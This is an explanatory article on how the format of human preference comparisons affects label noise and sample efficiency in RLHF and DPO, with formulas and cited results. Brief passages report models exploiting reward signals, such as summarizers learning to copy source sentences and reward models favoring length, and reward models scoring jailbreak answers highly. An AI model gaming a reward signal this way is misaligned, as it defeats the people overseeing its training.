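# How the format of preference comparisons affects noise and sample efficiency in RLHF

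## Preference data and what a model learns from it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of model outputs. Developers use it when people can tell which of two answers is better, such as which explanation is clearer, but can't write a formula for a good answer. The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label recording which response a person, called the annotator, preferred. Annotators can also rate responses, rank several of them, or mark their errors. The format affects how many labels are wrong and how much annotator time the training needs.

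### The three steps of RLHF

RLHF starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate answers that people wrote. The first step is to collect human judgments. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gathered several summaries of each Reddit post, from models and from the original posters, and asked annotators which of two was better.

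In the second step, the developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. They usually build it from the language model, with a new final layer that produces a number instead of the next word.

The third step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from each score:

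$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the language model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before this step. The penalty, weighted by $\beta$, grows as $\pi$ diverges from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It keeps the outputs varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. Annotators judge only a small share of the language model's outputs. For the rest, the reward model's scores replace their judgments, including where it has learned something they did not intend.

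### From choices to scores

Annotators give choices and the reward model gives scores. Most projects connect the two with the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

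Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, or sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. With equal scores, each response has a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that Elo ratings in chess work the same way, because the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

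Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For each preference pair it minimizes the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores response A two points above response B. The loss is 0.13 if the annotator chose A and 2.13 if the annotator chose B. The gradient on the scores is also about seven times as large in the second case, because it is proportional to the probability the model gave to the response the annotator rejected. A wrong label on an easy pair therefore does more damage than a wrong label on a close one.

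The Bradley-Terry model allows for some disagreement. When two responses' scores differ by 1, it predicts that annotators will choose the lower-scoring one about 27% of the time. It does not allow for accidental errors on obvious cases, because the predicted chance of choosing the lower-scoring response shrinks towards zero as the difference grows. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%.

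The formula uses only the differences between scores, so a model can learn only differences from the labels. Scores of 2 and 1 fit a set of choices exactly as well as scores of 102 and 101. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states more generally that adding any quantity that depends on the prompt alone to every score leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. Developers therefore set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. This shift does not change which language model is best in the third step, because it changes the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount. However, preference pairs cannot show whether the winner was any good. Four excellent responses and four terrible ones produce the same labels if the gaps between their scores are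 the same.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues began with the third step of RLHF and solved it on paper. For any reward $r$, they could write down the language model that best trades reward against drift, and they then turned the equation round to express the reward through that model:

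$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

The last term is impractical to compute, but it is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{chosen} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{rejected} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected} \mid x)}\right)$$

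Each DPO update makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting model, and gives the most weight to pairs the model currently orders wrongly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists much simpler code and more stable training as the practical gains. DPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption and the same labels, so it has no built-in protection against bad data, and the language model is trained directly on any label errors.

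### The formats, on one example

Take the prompt "Why is summer warmer than winter?" and four candidate responses.

- **A** explains in two sentences that the Earth's axis is tilted, so that in summer the sunlight falls more steeply and the days are longer.
- **B** gives the same explanation in four paragraphs with headings, and repeats itself.
- **C** is long, fluent and wrong. It attributes summer to the Earth being closer to the Sun, although the Earth is closest in early January, in the middle of the northern winter.
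- **D** is one line: "Because of the tilt of the Earth's axis."

| Format | What the annotator has to do | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | Say which is better, A or C | A |
| Rating of one | Rate B from 1 to 7 | 5 |
| Ranking | Put all four in order, best first | A, B, D, C |
| Strength of preference | Choose between A and D and say how much better the winner is | A, much better |
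| Marking of errors | Highlight anything false in C | The sentence about distance from the Sun |

The answers in the table provide different information. The choice of A over C does not show whether C lost because it is false or because it is longer, but the highlighted sentence does. The ranking of four responses contains six preference pairs. Only the rating of B scores a response independently of the others, which preference pairs cannot do.

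Activation contrasts, covered in a later section, differ from these formats in how developers use the label after the annotator has answered one of the questions in the table. A developer runs a language model on A and on C, records the internal activations (the numbers the network computes along the way) and takes the difference.

### Formats in well-known projects

Human annotators provided the labels in this history. Christiano and colleagues worked with simulated robots and Atari games, not text. Their annotators watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and either chose the one they preferred, called them equal, or said they could not compare them. The team recorded an "equal" answer as a label split evenly between the two clips and left out pairs judged incomparable. They used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to give them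 consistent absolute scores.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the approach to language models. Annotators chose the best of four continuations, on the reasoning that more options would spread the time spent reading the prompt. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) returned to pairs. Their annotators marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better, but the training loss used only which summary they preferred. The published dataset has 64,832 comparisons.

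*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used rankings to train InstructGPT. Annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI's stated reason for using rankings was speed. Annotators also rated each response's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes/no questions about it, such as whether it contained a made-up fact. OpenAI trained the reward model only on the comparisons.

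For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic collected preference data in live chat. At each turn, crowdworkers saw two responses, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. They could also indicate how strongly they preferred it. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the *more harmful* response, so each conversation grew more harmful. The researchers came to think that this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to have people choose the better response instead.

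For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons. Annotators wrote a prompt, had to choose one of two responses, and graded their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Meta preferred pairs to other schemes mainly because they allowed a greater variety of prompts. It also used the grades in the training loss, which subtracts a margin from the gap between the two responses' scores. The margin is larger for stronger preferences, so a "significantly better" response needs a larger score gap before the loss becomes small.

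Unlike Llama 2, the other language-model projects that collected a preference strength or a rating either ignored it in the reward model's loss or used it only as a filter. Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course that almost everyone still trains on pairs reduced to "chosen" and "rejected" and keeps any ratings separate. Some newer datasets do use the extra annotations. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) asked human annotators to choose between two responses, give yes/no labels for whether each one leaked sensitive information or left out something the task needed, and write down their reasons. In one of its two training set-ups, an AI judge reads these human annotations before it compares and labels new responses to the same prompt.

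### Noise, spurious correlation and efficiency

Label noise occurs when the recorded label differs from the preference it is meant to record. For example, an annotator might think A is better but click on C by mistake, or prefer C only because there was no time to check its claim. Noise has many sources, including carelessness and comparisons that are hard to judge. Disagreement between two annotators is not always noise, since they may want different things from an answer.

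Spurious correlations are a different problem, and they can exist even when every label is careful. A correlation is spurious when a property predicts the label but isn't what the preference is about. Suppose annotators care about correctness, and in most pairs they see, the longer response is also the correct one. A reward model can then lower its loss by rewarding length, which will lead it to score C too highly. Here correctness is the core feature and length is the spurious one. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't distinguish between them, because any property on which the two responses differ can account for the label. Because A and B are equally correct, a choice between them teaches the model almost nothing about correctness and a good deal about length and headings.

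Ziegler and colleagues saw a likely case early on, when their summarization models learned to copy whole sentences from the source text and human annotators rated the results highly. The team had told annotators to penalize inaccuracy but had not told them to penalize copying, and it suspected that some were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy.

Sample efficiency is how good the trained model becomes for a given number of labels, or for a given amount of annotator time. These two measures can rank formats in opposite orders. For example, choosing between A and C might take one minute, while ranking all four responses takes three minutes and improves the reward model twice as much. The ranking is better per label, but three choices made in the same three minutes would improve the model more.

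Christiano and colleagues found that longer video clips helped more per comparison but less per frame. Annotators spent most of their time on very short clips working out what was going on. Beyond a certain clip length, the time they needed grew roughly linearly with the length of the clip. The team chose the shortest clip length in that linear range.

Annotators comparing texts spend much of their time reading, so extra questions about what they have already read add little time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), human annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long responses. When they also marked the passages they liked and disliked, the total rose 9% to 455 seconds, but the work yielded an average of 10.4 training pairs instead of one, making it more than nine times as fast per pair. This somewhat overstates the method's advantage. All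 but one of those pairs are synthetic, made by having a language model rewrite each disliked passage, and a model is unlikely to learn as much from pairs based on the same two responses as from ten independent choices.

Other additions take far longer. The human evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) needed just under a minute to judge an item and then another four and a half to five minutes to explain their reasoning aloud. An explained judgment therefore has to be as useful as about six plain ones to justify the extra time. On very short items, the format may hardly affect the time. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant difference in speed between comparing captions and rating them, at around ten seconds per rating, though it had only eight participants.

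The cost of annotators' time also varies. *JudgmentBench* (2026) collected 1,539 scores against written criteria and 1,530 pairwise preferences from human annotators in about 242 hours. It valued some annotators' time at $125 an hour and others' at $1,000, for a total of $48,500 for the dataset. At these rates, the number of labels is a poor guide to what a format costs.

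## Where label noise comes from and what it costs

A recorded label can differ from the preference behind it for four main reasons. Errors from lapses of attention and close calls average out as a project collects more labels. Errors correlated with a feature such as response length persist, and real disagreement between annotators averages to a compromise between their preferences.

Slips are accidents, such as clicking on the wrong response. If they are equally common on every kind of pair, they pull each win rate towards 50%, but the better response still wins more often, so enough labels recover the right order.

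Labels on close calls are random even when nobody makes a mistake. In the example about the seasons, A and B give the same explanation, and a careful annotator might choose A one day and B the next. The Bradley-Terry model predicts an even split for equal scores, so it treats neither choice as an error. Over many labels, the split approaches its true value, and the reward model gives the two responses similar scores. Researchers who count every label that contradicts the true order as noise will still count many labels on close calls, which raises the noise rates they report.

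Annotators can also disagree because they want different things. Someone who wants to understand the seasons will choose A over the one-line answer D, while someone in a hurry may choose D, and both labels are correct. With more labels, we can measure the mix of annotators more precisely, but a single score cannot suit both groups. The task format can also cause disagreement, as a later section on ratings and choices describes.

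Systematic error occurs when annotators make the same mistake repeatedly. If they don't have time to check facts and so choose the longer answer, they will prefer C, the long wrong answer, to D every time. Collecting more labels the same way only strengthens the pattern, and the reward model learns length as a spurious feature.

### Agreement and accuracy

Projects rarely have a correct label to check against, so they measure how often two annotators agree. Suppose each annotator is right with probability $a$ and their errors are independent. With only two options, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

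$$P(\text{agree}) = a^2 + (1-a)^2, \qquad a = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2P(\text{agree}) - 1}}{2}$$

Agreement of 70% therefore implies that each annotator is right about 82% of the time. Accuracy is higher than agreement because a single annotator's error is enough to produce a disagreement. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites 73% agreement between InstructGPT's human annotators, which would imply 84% accuracy. Under the same assumptions, a majority vote of three annotators who are each 82% accurate is right about 91% of the time.

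The formula underestimates error when annotators share a bias. Two people who always choose the longer response agree 100% of the time, however often the longer response is wrong. It overestimates error when annotators differ in values. If two annotators record their own preferences perfectly but want the same answer in only 70% of cases, the formula gives each an 18% error rate, although neither has made an error. Two people with opposite tastes would agree less than half the time, which is impossible under the formula.

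Differences in difficulty between pairs also distort the result. Suppose every annotator gets the obvious half of the pairs right and can only guess on the rest. Their accuracy and agreement are both 75%, but the formula converts 75% agreement into 85% accuracy. The errors cluster on the hard pairs, so they are not independent even if each annotator works alone.

### The cost of random flips

Suppose annotators prefer A to B with probability $\tfrac12 + d$, and a fraction $e$ of the labels flip at random. A recorded label favors A if the annotator preferred A and the label stayed as it was, or if the annotator preferred B and the label flipped:

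$$(1-e)\left(\tfrac12 + d\right) + e\left(\tfrac12 - d\right) = \tfrac12 + (1-2e)\,d$$

Flipping each label with probability $e$ shrinks A's lead over 50% from $d$ to $(1-2e)d$. For a near-even comparison, the average of $n$ labels has a standard error of about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ with or without flips. To detect the smaller lead just as reliably, the standard error must shrink by the same factor, which takes $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels.

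| Labels flipped | Remaining share of the lead | Labels needed, compared with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times |

The multiplier is larger for one-sided comparisons, because flips also make their labels more variable. If 95% of annotators prefer A, a 20% flip rate raises the number of labels needed about tenfold. The total is still around a hundredth of the number needed when 55% prefer A and the flip rate is the same.

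Close calls dilute a dataset in a similar way. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, using a simulation with a small neural network and no language model or annotators. They generated 16,384 training comparisons from a known reward, then replaced the preference probability in 10% to 80% of them with a random value between 40% and 60%. Regret, the reward lost by choosing with the learned scores instead of the true ones, grew with the share of ambiguous pairs. Replacing a share $m$ of labels with coin tosses multiplies the average lead by $1-m$, so making 40% of the pairs ambiguous weakens the signal about as much as flipping 20% of the labels.

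Luo and colleagues also proved an upper bound on regret that depends on how clear the preferences are. Without any assumption about clarity, the bound grows with the cube root of the reward model's squared error. As comparisons with the best response become clear-cut, the bound approaches the squared error. Ignoring constants, a squared error of 0.01 gives a bound of about 0.22 in the first case and close to 0.01 in the second. When the best response is far ahead, the reward model's scores can be off by a fair amount and still rank it first.

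### Training on noisy labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) estimated in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* that 20–40% of the preference pairs used to train language models are noisy. They counted a label as noisy if it contradicted a trusted reference, such as an expert's judgment, so the estimate includes close calls and some real disagreement. They cite noise rates of 19–37% for human crowdworkers on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. For AI judges, they cite 15–34% on the same questions and about 41% on Meta's helpfulness and safety data.

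To measure the effect on training, they simulated the labels. They treated the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the true preferences and sampled eight responses to each prompt from T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters. They grouped the responses into four pairs and introduced noise in one of three ways:

- They flipped labels at random, whatever the pair.
- They drew each label from Bradley-Terry probabilities, so that most errors fell on close calls.
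- They added random error to each response's score before comparing the two.

They then trained the language model with DPO and measured its win rate, the share of new prompts on which its response had a higher true score than the starting model's.

Below 30% noise, another 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20–30 points. The formula for random flips predicts this acceleration: raising noise from 10% to 20% multiplies the number of labels needed by 1.8, and raising it from 30% to 40% multiplies that number by 4. Even with 45% noise, the trained model beat the starting model more than half the time. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, it did slightly worse than the starting model.

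At the same error rate, all three kinds of noise did similar harm, but filtering helped with only two of them. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs in which the better response had a predicted win probability above 80%. This discarded more than half the data and still improved the win rate when the noise came from close calls or scoring error. It did not help against random flips, which are as common on obvious pairs as on close ones. The filter used the true scores, which real projects do not have, so the gains in practice would probably be smaller. Strengthening DPO's penalty on drift from the starting model did not reduce the harm from noise.

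Shen and colleagues randomly flipped labels in four public datasets, including HH-RLHF (Anthropic's human-labeled helpfulness and harmlessness data) and UltraFeedback (labeled by an AI judge). They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters and reported that accuracy was largely unaffected until they had flipped 30–40% of the labels. At 30%, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The low end of that range is a serious loss, because guessing gives 50% accuracy. A model that starts at 70% accuracy and keeps 79% of it is right only about 55% of the time.

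These results come from small or older models. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) flipped 20% of the UltraFeedback labels at random and used them to train Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model and averages log-probability over response length. An AI judge compared the model's answers with a fixed set of answers, correcting for length. The win rate was 25.1%, compared with 32.1% when they trained on the original labels. This 7-point loss fits the earlier finding that moderate random noise does moderate damage.

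### Why accuracy can hold while probabilities change

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which response it scores higher. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time. With 30% of labels flipped, A wins only 66% of the recorded comparisons, and a reward model that fits these labels will score A about 0.7 higher than B, instead of 2.2. It still ranks A first, so its accuracy is unchanged. But it is now poorly calibrated, because it predicts a 66% chance that annotators prefer A when the actual rate is 90%.

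Shen and colleagues found that as they flipped more labels, predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, but calibration error fell. For a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, the error dropped from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% flipped. This is likely because the model trained on the original labels was overconfident on the test pairs, and the flips happened to bring the predictions closer to the model's real accuracy. Low calibration error alone does not make a reward model useful, since one that predicts 50% for every pair would have zero error on their measure but could not rank any responses.

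The reinforcement learning step weighs the reward model's scores against a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If noise shrinks the differences between scores and developers don't adjust the penalty weight $\beta$, the penalty has more influence and the language model changes less.

### Flips that follow length

Random flips are a mild test because the errors don't systematically favor one kind of response. Cho and colleagues compared them with flips that depended on response length and made shorter answers win more often. They trained the language model Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF with three methods: DPO; Dr. DPO, a version meant to tolerate wrong labels; and their own method, GAPO. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which each trained model favored the preferred response.

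| Labels flipped | DPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr. DPO, random flips | Dr. DPO, flips by length | GAPO, random flips | GAPO, flips by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 51.7 | 65.4 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 54.3 | 64.2 | 49.2 | 64.9 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 54.3 | 62.7 | 48.3 | 62.8 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 44.9 | 59.8 | 52.0 |

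Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered DPO's accuracy by one point, while flipping 10% according to length lowered it by almost twelve, to barely better than guessing. The length-dependent errors formed a pattern that the model could learn. DPO did slightly better at 20% than at 10%, so differences of two or three points may be chance, but the gap between the two kinds of noise is much larger.

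Dr. DPO did well against random flips but fell below 50% once the length-dependent flips reached 20%, possibly because a method designed to discount labels that fit badly can also discount correct ones. Once a model has learned that shorter answers win, correct labels that contradict this rule fit badly.

To find pairs with fragile margins, GAPO slightly shifts the model's parameters in the direction that most reduces a batch's average margin and measures how far each pair's margin falls. It then gives the pairs with the largest falls less weight in the update. In a test with 20% of labels randomly flipped, 30.1% of labels were wrong in the lowest-weighted fifth of pairs, compared with 16.9% in the highest-weighted fifth. The method therefore reduces the influence of wrong labels but doesn't reliably identify them, since most of the pairs it gives less weight are correctly labeled.

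GAPO clearly outperformed DPO when 10% of labels had length-dependent flips, but both scored 52.0% at 40%. GAPO's advantage elsewhere comes partly from a higher starting point. On Mistral-7B, it lost 7.9 points with 20% random flips, slightly more than SimPO did. Changing how training weights the pairs can reduce the effect of a moderate bias, but the experiment provides no evidence that it can overcome a heavy one.

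### Hidden context

Disagreement between annotators is harder to classify, because nothing in a preference pair shows why two people chose differently. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed, or a passing lapse of judgment.

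They proved that training with the Bradley-Terry loss settles such differences by a voting rule, the Borda count. With unlimited comparisons between evenly sampled pairs, and no limit on what the reward model can represent, it ranks the responses in a set $\mathcal{A}$ by their average chance of winning:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

Random label flips at a rate $e$ below 50% turn every Borda count into $e + (1-2e)\,BC(a)$, which preserves the order. More generally, Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the learned order matches the order of average values if hidden context adds independent noise of the same kind to every response. Many slips and close calls meet that condition, but it often fails when annotators have different interests.

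Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of satisfaction when an answer mentions the grant and 20% gain 10 points. Mentioning it raises average satisfaction by 1.2 points, but an answer that does so loses 80% of comparisons, so the reward model gives that answer the lower score. If the low-income students gained only 2 points, mentioning the grant would lower average satisfaction by 0.4 points, but every label would be the same. No number of comparisons can distinguish these two cases, and the researchers proved that this problem affects any method that learns from comparisons alone.

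Their alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response, and training minimizes

$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(\text{chosen}) - \mu(\text{rejected})}{\sqrt{\sigma(\text{chosen})^2 + \sigma(\text{rejected})^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If annotators are divided over a kind of response, the model can fit their labels by giving it a large $\sigma$. Unlike ordinary statistical uncertainty, this spread does not disappear as the dataset grows. A second version gives each response a probability for each of several fixed scores.

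The method also gives an $r^2$ for a whole dataset, which is the share of the variation in scores that the responses explain. In HH-RLHF, human annotators judged one part of the data for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. With the mean-and-deviation version, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The lower combined value showed that the labels followed different standards, even though the method had no information about which standard applied to which pair. Careless annotators can also lower $r^2$, so a low value does not identify the cause.

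Mixing the two standards also made reward models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 25% of cases, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness data. The second version of distributional preference learning reduced the rate to 13% when they scored each response near the bottom of its range, at its 1st percentile, so that a response had to do well by both standards to score highly. Accuracy on the helpfulness data was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary reward model.

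Developers who record which annotator gave each label can also train a reward model for each annotator. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) did this for scripted users with different preferences about how a simulated robot should move. Standard reinforcement learning still served some users poorly because the robot's behavior was harder to optimize for their reward models.

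## How much a comparison tells, and which pairs to label

Even a correct label can teach a reward model very little if the two responses hardly differ or if the winner was obvious in advance. A developer who can pay for 10,000 labels must therefore choose which pairs to have labeled and whether to have any of them labeled more than once.

### The information in one label

The last layer of a reward model multiplies each feature of a response by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. The features are numbers that the rest of the network computes. For one pair, let $d$ be the difference between the two responses' features and $w$ the weights. The Bradley-Terry model gives the first response a chance $p = \sigma(w \cdot d)$ of winning, and one label carries this much information about the weights:

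$$I = p(1-p)\, d d^\top$$

To derive it, let $y$ be 1 if the first response wins and 0 if it loses. The log-probability of the label changes with the weights at the rate $(y-p)\,d$. Fisher information, the standard measure of how precisely data can determine a parameter, is the average square of this rate, and the average of $(y-p)^2$ is $p(1-p)$. Information adds over independent labels, and with many labels the inverse of the total approximates the variance of the estimated weights.

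The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the label. It is highest, at 0.25, when both responses are equally likely to win, and approaches zero as one response becomes certain to win. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which shows little about how good either player is.

The outer product $d d^\top$ is a square table containing the product of each pair of feature differences, including each difference multiplied by itself. It shows which weights the label can help to estimate. Suppose the features in the example about the seasons are correctness and length. The label on A and B can help only with the weight on length. A and C differ in both features, since A is correct and shorter. If the two differences are the same size, the label depends only on the weight on correctness minus the weight on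 length, so repeated labels on this pair can't determine either weight alone. Adding labels on A and B would make it possible to estimate both.

With a single feature of weight 1, the information is $d^2\,p(1-p)$:

| Feature difference $d$ | Chance that the better response wins | $d^2$ | $p(1-p)$ | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.25 | 0.235 | 0.06 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 5.76 | 0.076 | 0.44 |
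| 6 | 99.8% | 36 | 0.0025 | 0.09 |

Under this model, a label gives the most information when the reward gap is about 2.4. One label there gives about as much information as seven at a gap of 0.5 or five at a gap of 6, so near-identical and lopsided pairs both waste labels. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) notes that comparing two identical alternatives gives no information.

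Near-identical pairs are uninformative because $d$ is small, not because the result is uncertain. Two responses can differ on many features whose effects cancel out. Each response then has an even chance of winning, but $d$ is large and the pair is highly informative. A later section covers the deliberate use of such ties.

### Errors on similar responses

The table assumes that labels depart from the better response only as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. If a fraction $e$ of labels also flip, the recorded chance of winning becomes $q = e + (1-2e)p$, and the information falls to

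$$\frac{\big[(1-2e)\,p(1-p)\big]^2}{q(1-q)}\, d d^\top$$

The next table compares two error patterns for the same three pairs. In the last column, annotators flip 30% of labels on the most similar pair, 5% on the middle one and none on the most different one.

| Feature difference | No flips | 5% flipped on every pair | More flips on similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.009 |
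| 2.4 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.004 | 0.09 |

When errors are concentrated in pairs of similar responses, those pairs provide almost no information. The middle pair now provides about 28 times as much information as the most similar pair, up from seven times. This is a reason to choose pairs whose responses differ more.

Labeling errors that are equally common on all pairs do the most damage on pairs where one response is much better. At a reward difference of 6, the worse response should win only about once in 400 comparisons, and the size of the weight has to be estimated from those rare upsets. If annotators pick the wrong response by mistake 5% of the time, nearly all the upsets are mistakes. The best pairs to label therefore depend on where annotators make errors, which a project can check by having several people label the same sample of pairs.

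### Three labels on one pair, or one on each of three

Many projects collect several labels for each pair and keep the majority. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

Taking a majority vote of three labels per pair lowers the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. By the flip-rate formula in the previous section, a project needs 2.8 times as many pairs with 20% errors as with clean data, and 1.6 times as many with 10.4% errors. Since voting uses three labels per pair, it needs 4.8 times as many labels as clean data. Voting therefore takes about 1.7 times as many labels as labeling new pairs once to reach the same result.

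Some of this loss occurs because a majority vote records 3–0 and 2–1 as the same result. If the developer keeps all three labels, their total information is $3p(1-p)\,dd^\top$, the same as for three labels on different pairs with the same $d$. But other pairs usually have a different $d$, so they also provide information about other weights.

Repeated labels are still useful for a test set, where a wrong label makes a good reward model look bad, and for measuring how often annotators agree. They also make sense when suitable responses are scarcer than annotators. They do not correct errors that all three annotators share, such as favoring the longer answer.

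### Repeated comparisons when annotators differ

Repeated labels from the same person can also show how strongly that person prefers one answer. In the Pell Grant example from the previous section, 80% of students lose 1 point from an answer that mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain 10 points in one case and 2 points in the other. If each student's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that answer wins about 42% of comparisons in the first case and 39% in the second. It loses overall in both cases, although it raises average satisfaction in the first. If the same students answered repeatedly, those with 10 points to gain would choose the grant answer almost every time, and those with 2 points to gain would choose it 88% of the time.

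In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) study how many times each user must compare the same two models on the same task before language models can be ranked by average satisfaction across users and tasks. One comparison for each user and task is not enough, however many users take part. If $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in average satisfaction between two models, the number of repeats must grow in proportion to $\log(1/\Delta)$, and they give methods for which it grows no faster.

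The lower bound follows from the probabilities of repeated choices. If a user prefers the first model with probability $p$, the probability of any sequence of $k$ choices is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $k$. Two populations of users can have the same averages of $p$, $p^2$ and so on up to $p^k$, which makes every such sequence equally likely in both, even though one population is more satisfied on average with the first model and the other with the second.

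The obvious method estimates each user's preference by maximum likelihood, limits it to the allowed range and averages the results. Aiyer and Shao show that this can need on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ repeats, because limiting the range biases the estimates. For a gap of 0.01, $1/\Delta^2$ is 10,000 and $\log(1/\Delta)$ is 4.6, ignoring constants. Another of their methods stops after a random number of repeats and gives more weight to the later ones to compensate. In the worst case it still needs on the order of $\log(1/\Delta)$ repeats, but the average number doesn't grow as the gap shrinks. In a simulation, that average stayed between 1 and 2.24.

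These results depend on the strong assumptions that every user has the same known level of randomness and that repeated answers are independent, although a real person is likely to remember an earlier choice. The experiments used simulated users, some based on human votes. Without these assumptions, the previous section's proof that comparisons cannot reveal average satisfaction still holds. Collecting three labels from three different people does not help either, because the labels don't show how consistent any one person is.

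### Choosing pairs by their information

Active learning uses the current reward model to decide which pairs annotators should label next. In Shen, Sun and Ton's method, the developer first trains a reward model on a small labeled set. The model then supplies the features and an estimated winning probability for every unlabeled pair, and the developer chooses the batch whose total information has the largest determinant. After annotators label the batch, the developer retrains the model and repeats the process.

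The determinant is zero if any combination of weights remains completely undetermined. A batch scores badly if the two responses differ in the same way in every pair, even if each pair is informative by itself. Another version adds the information from earlier labels, so that the new batch covers what those labels didn't. Checking every possible batch would take far too long, so the method approximates how much each pair adds and picks the highest-ranked pairs.

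They tested eight selection rules on two datasets with language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The two determinant-based rules that use the full information formula gave the best and most stable results. The other rules included choosing the pairs whose predicted preference is closest to 50–50, which ignores $d$, and choosing those with the largest predicted score gap, which ignores the drop in $p(1-p)$. Comparing responses to different prompts also made labeling more efficient.

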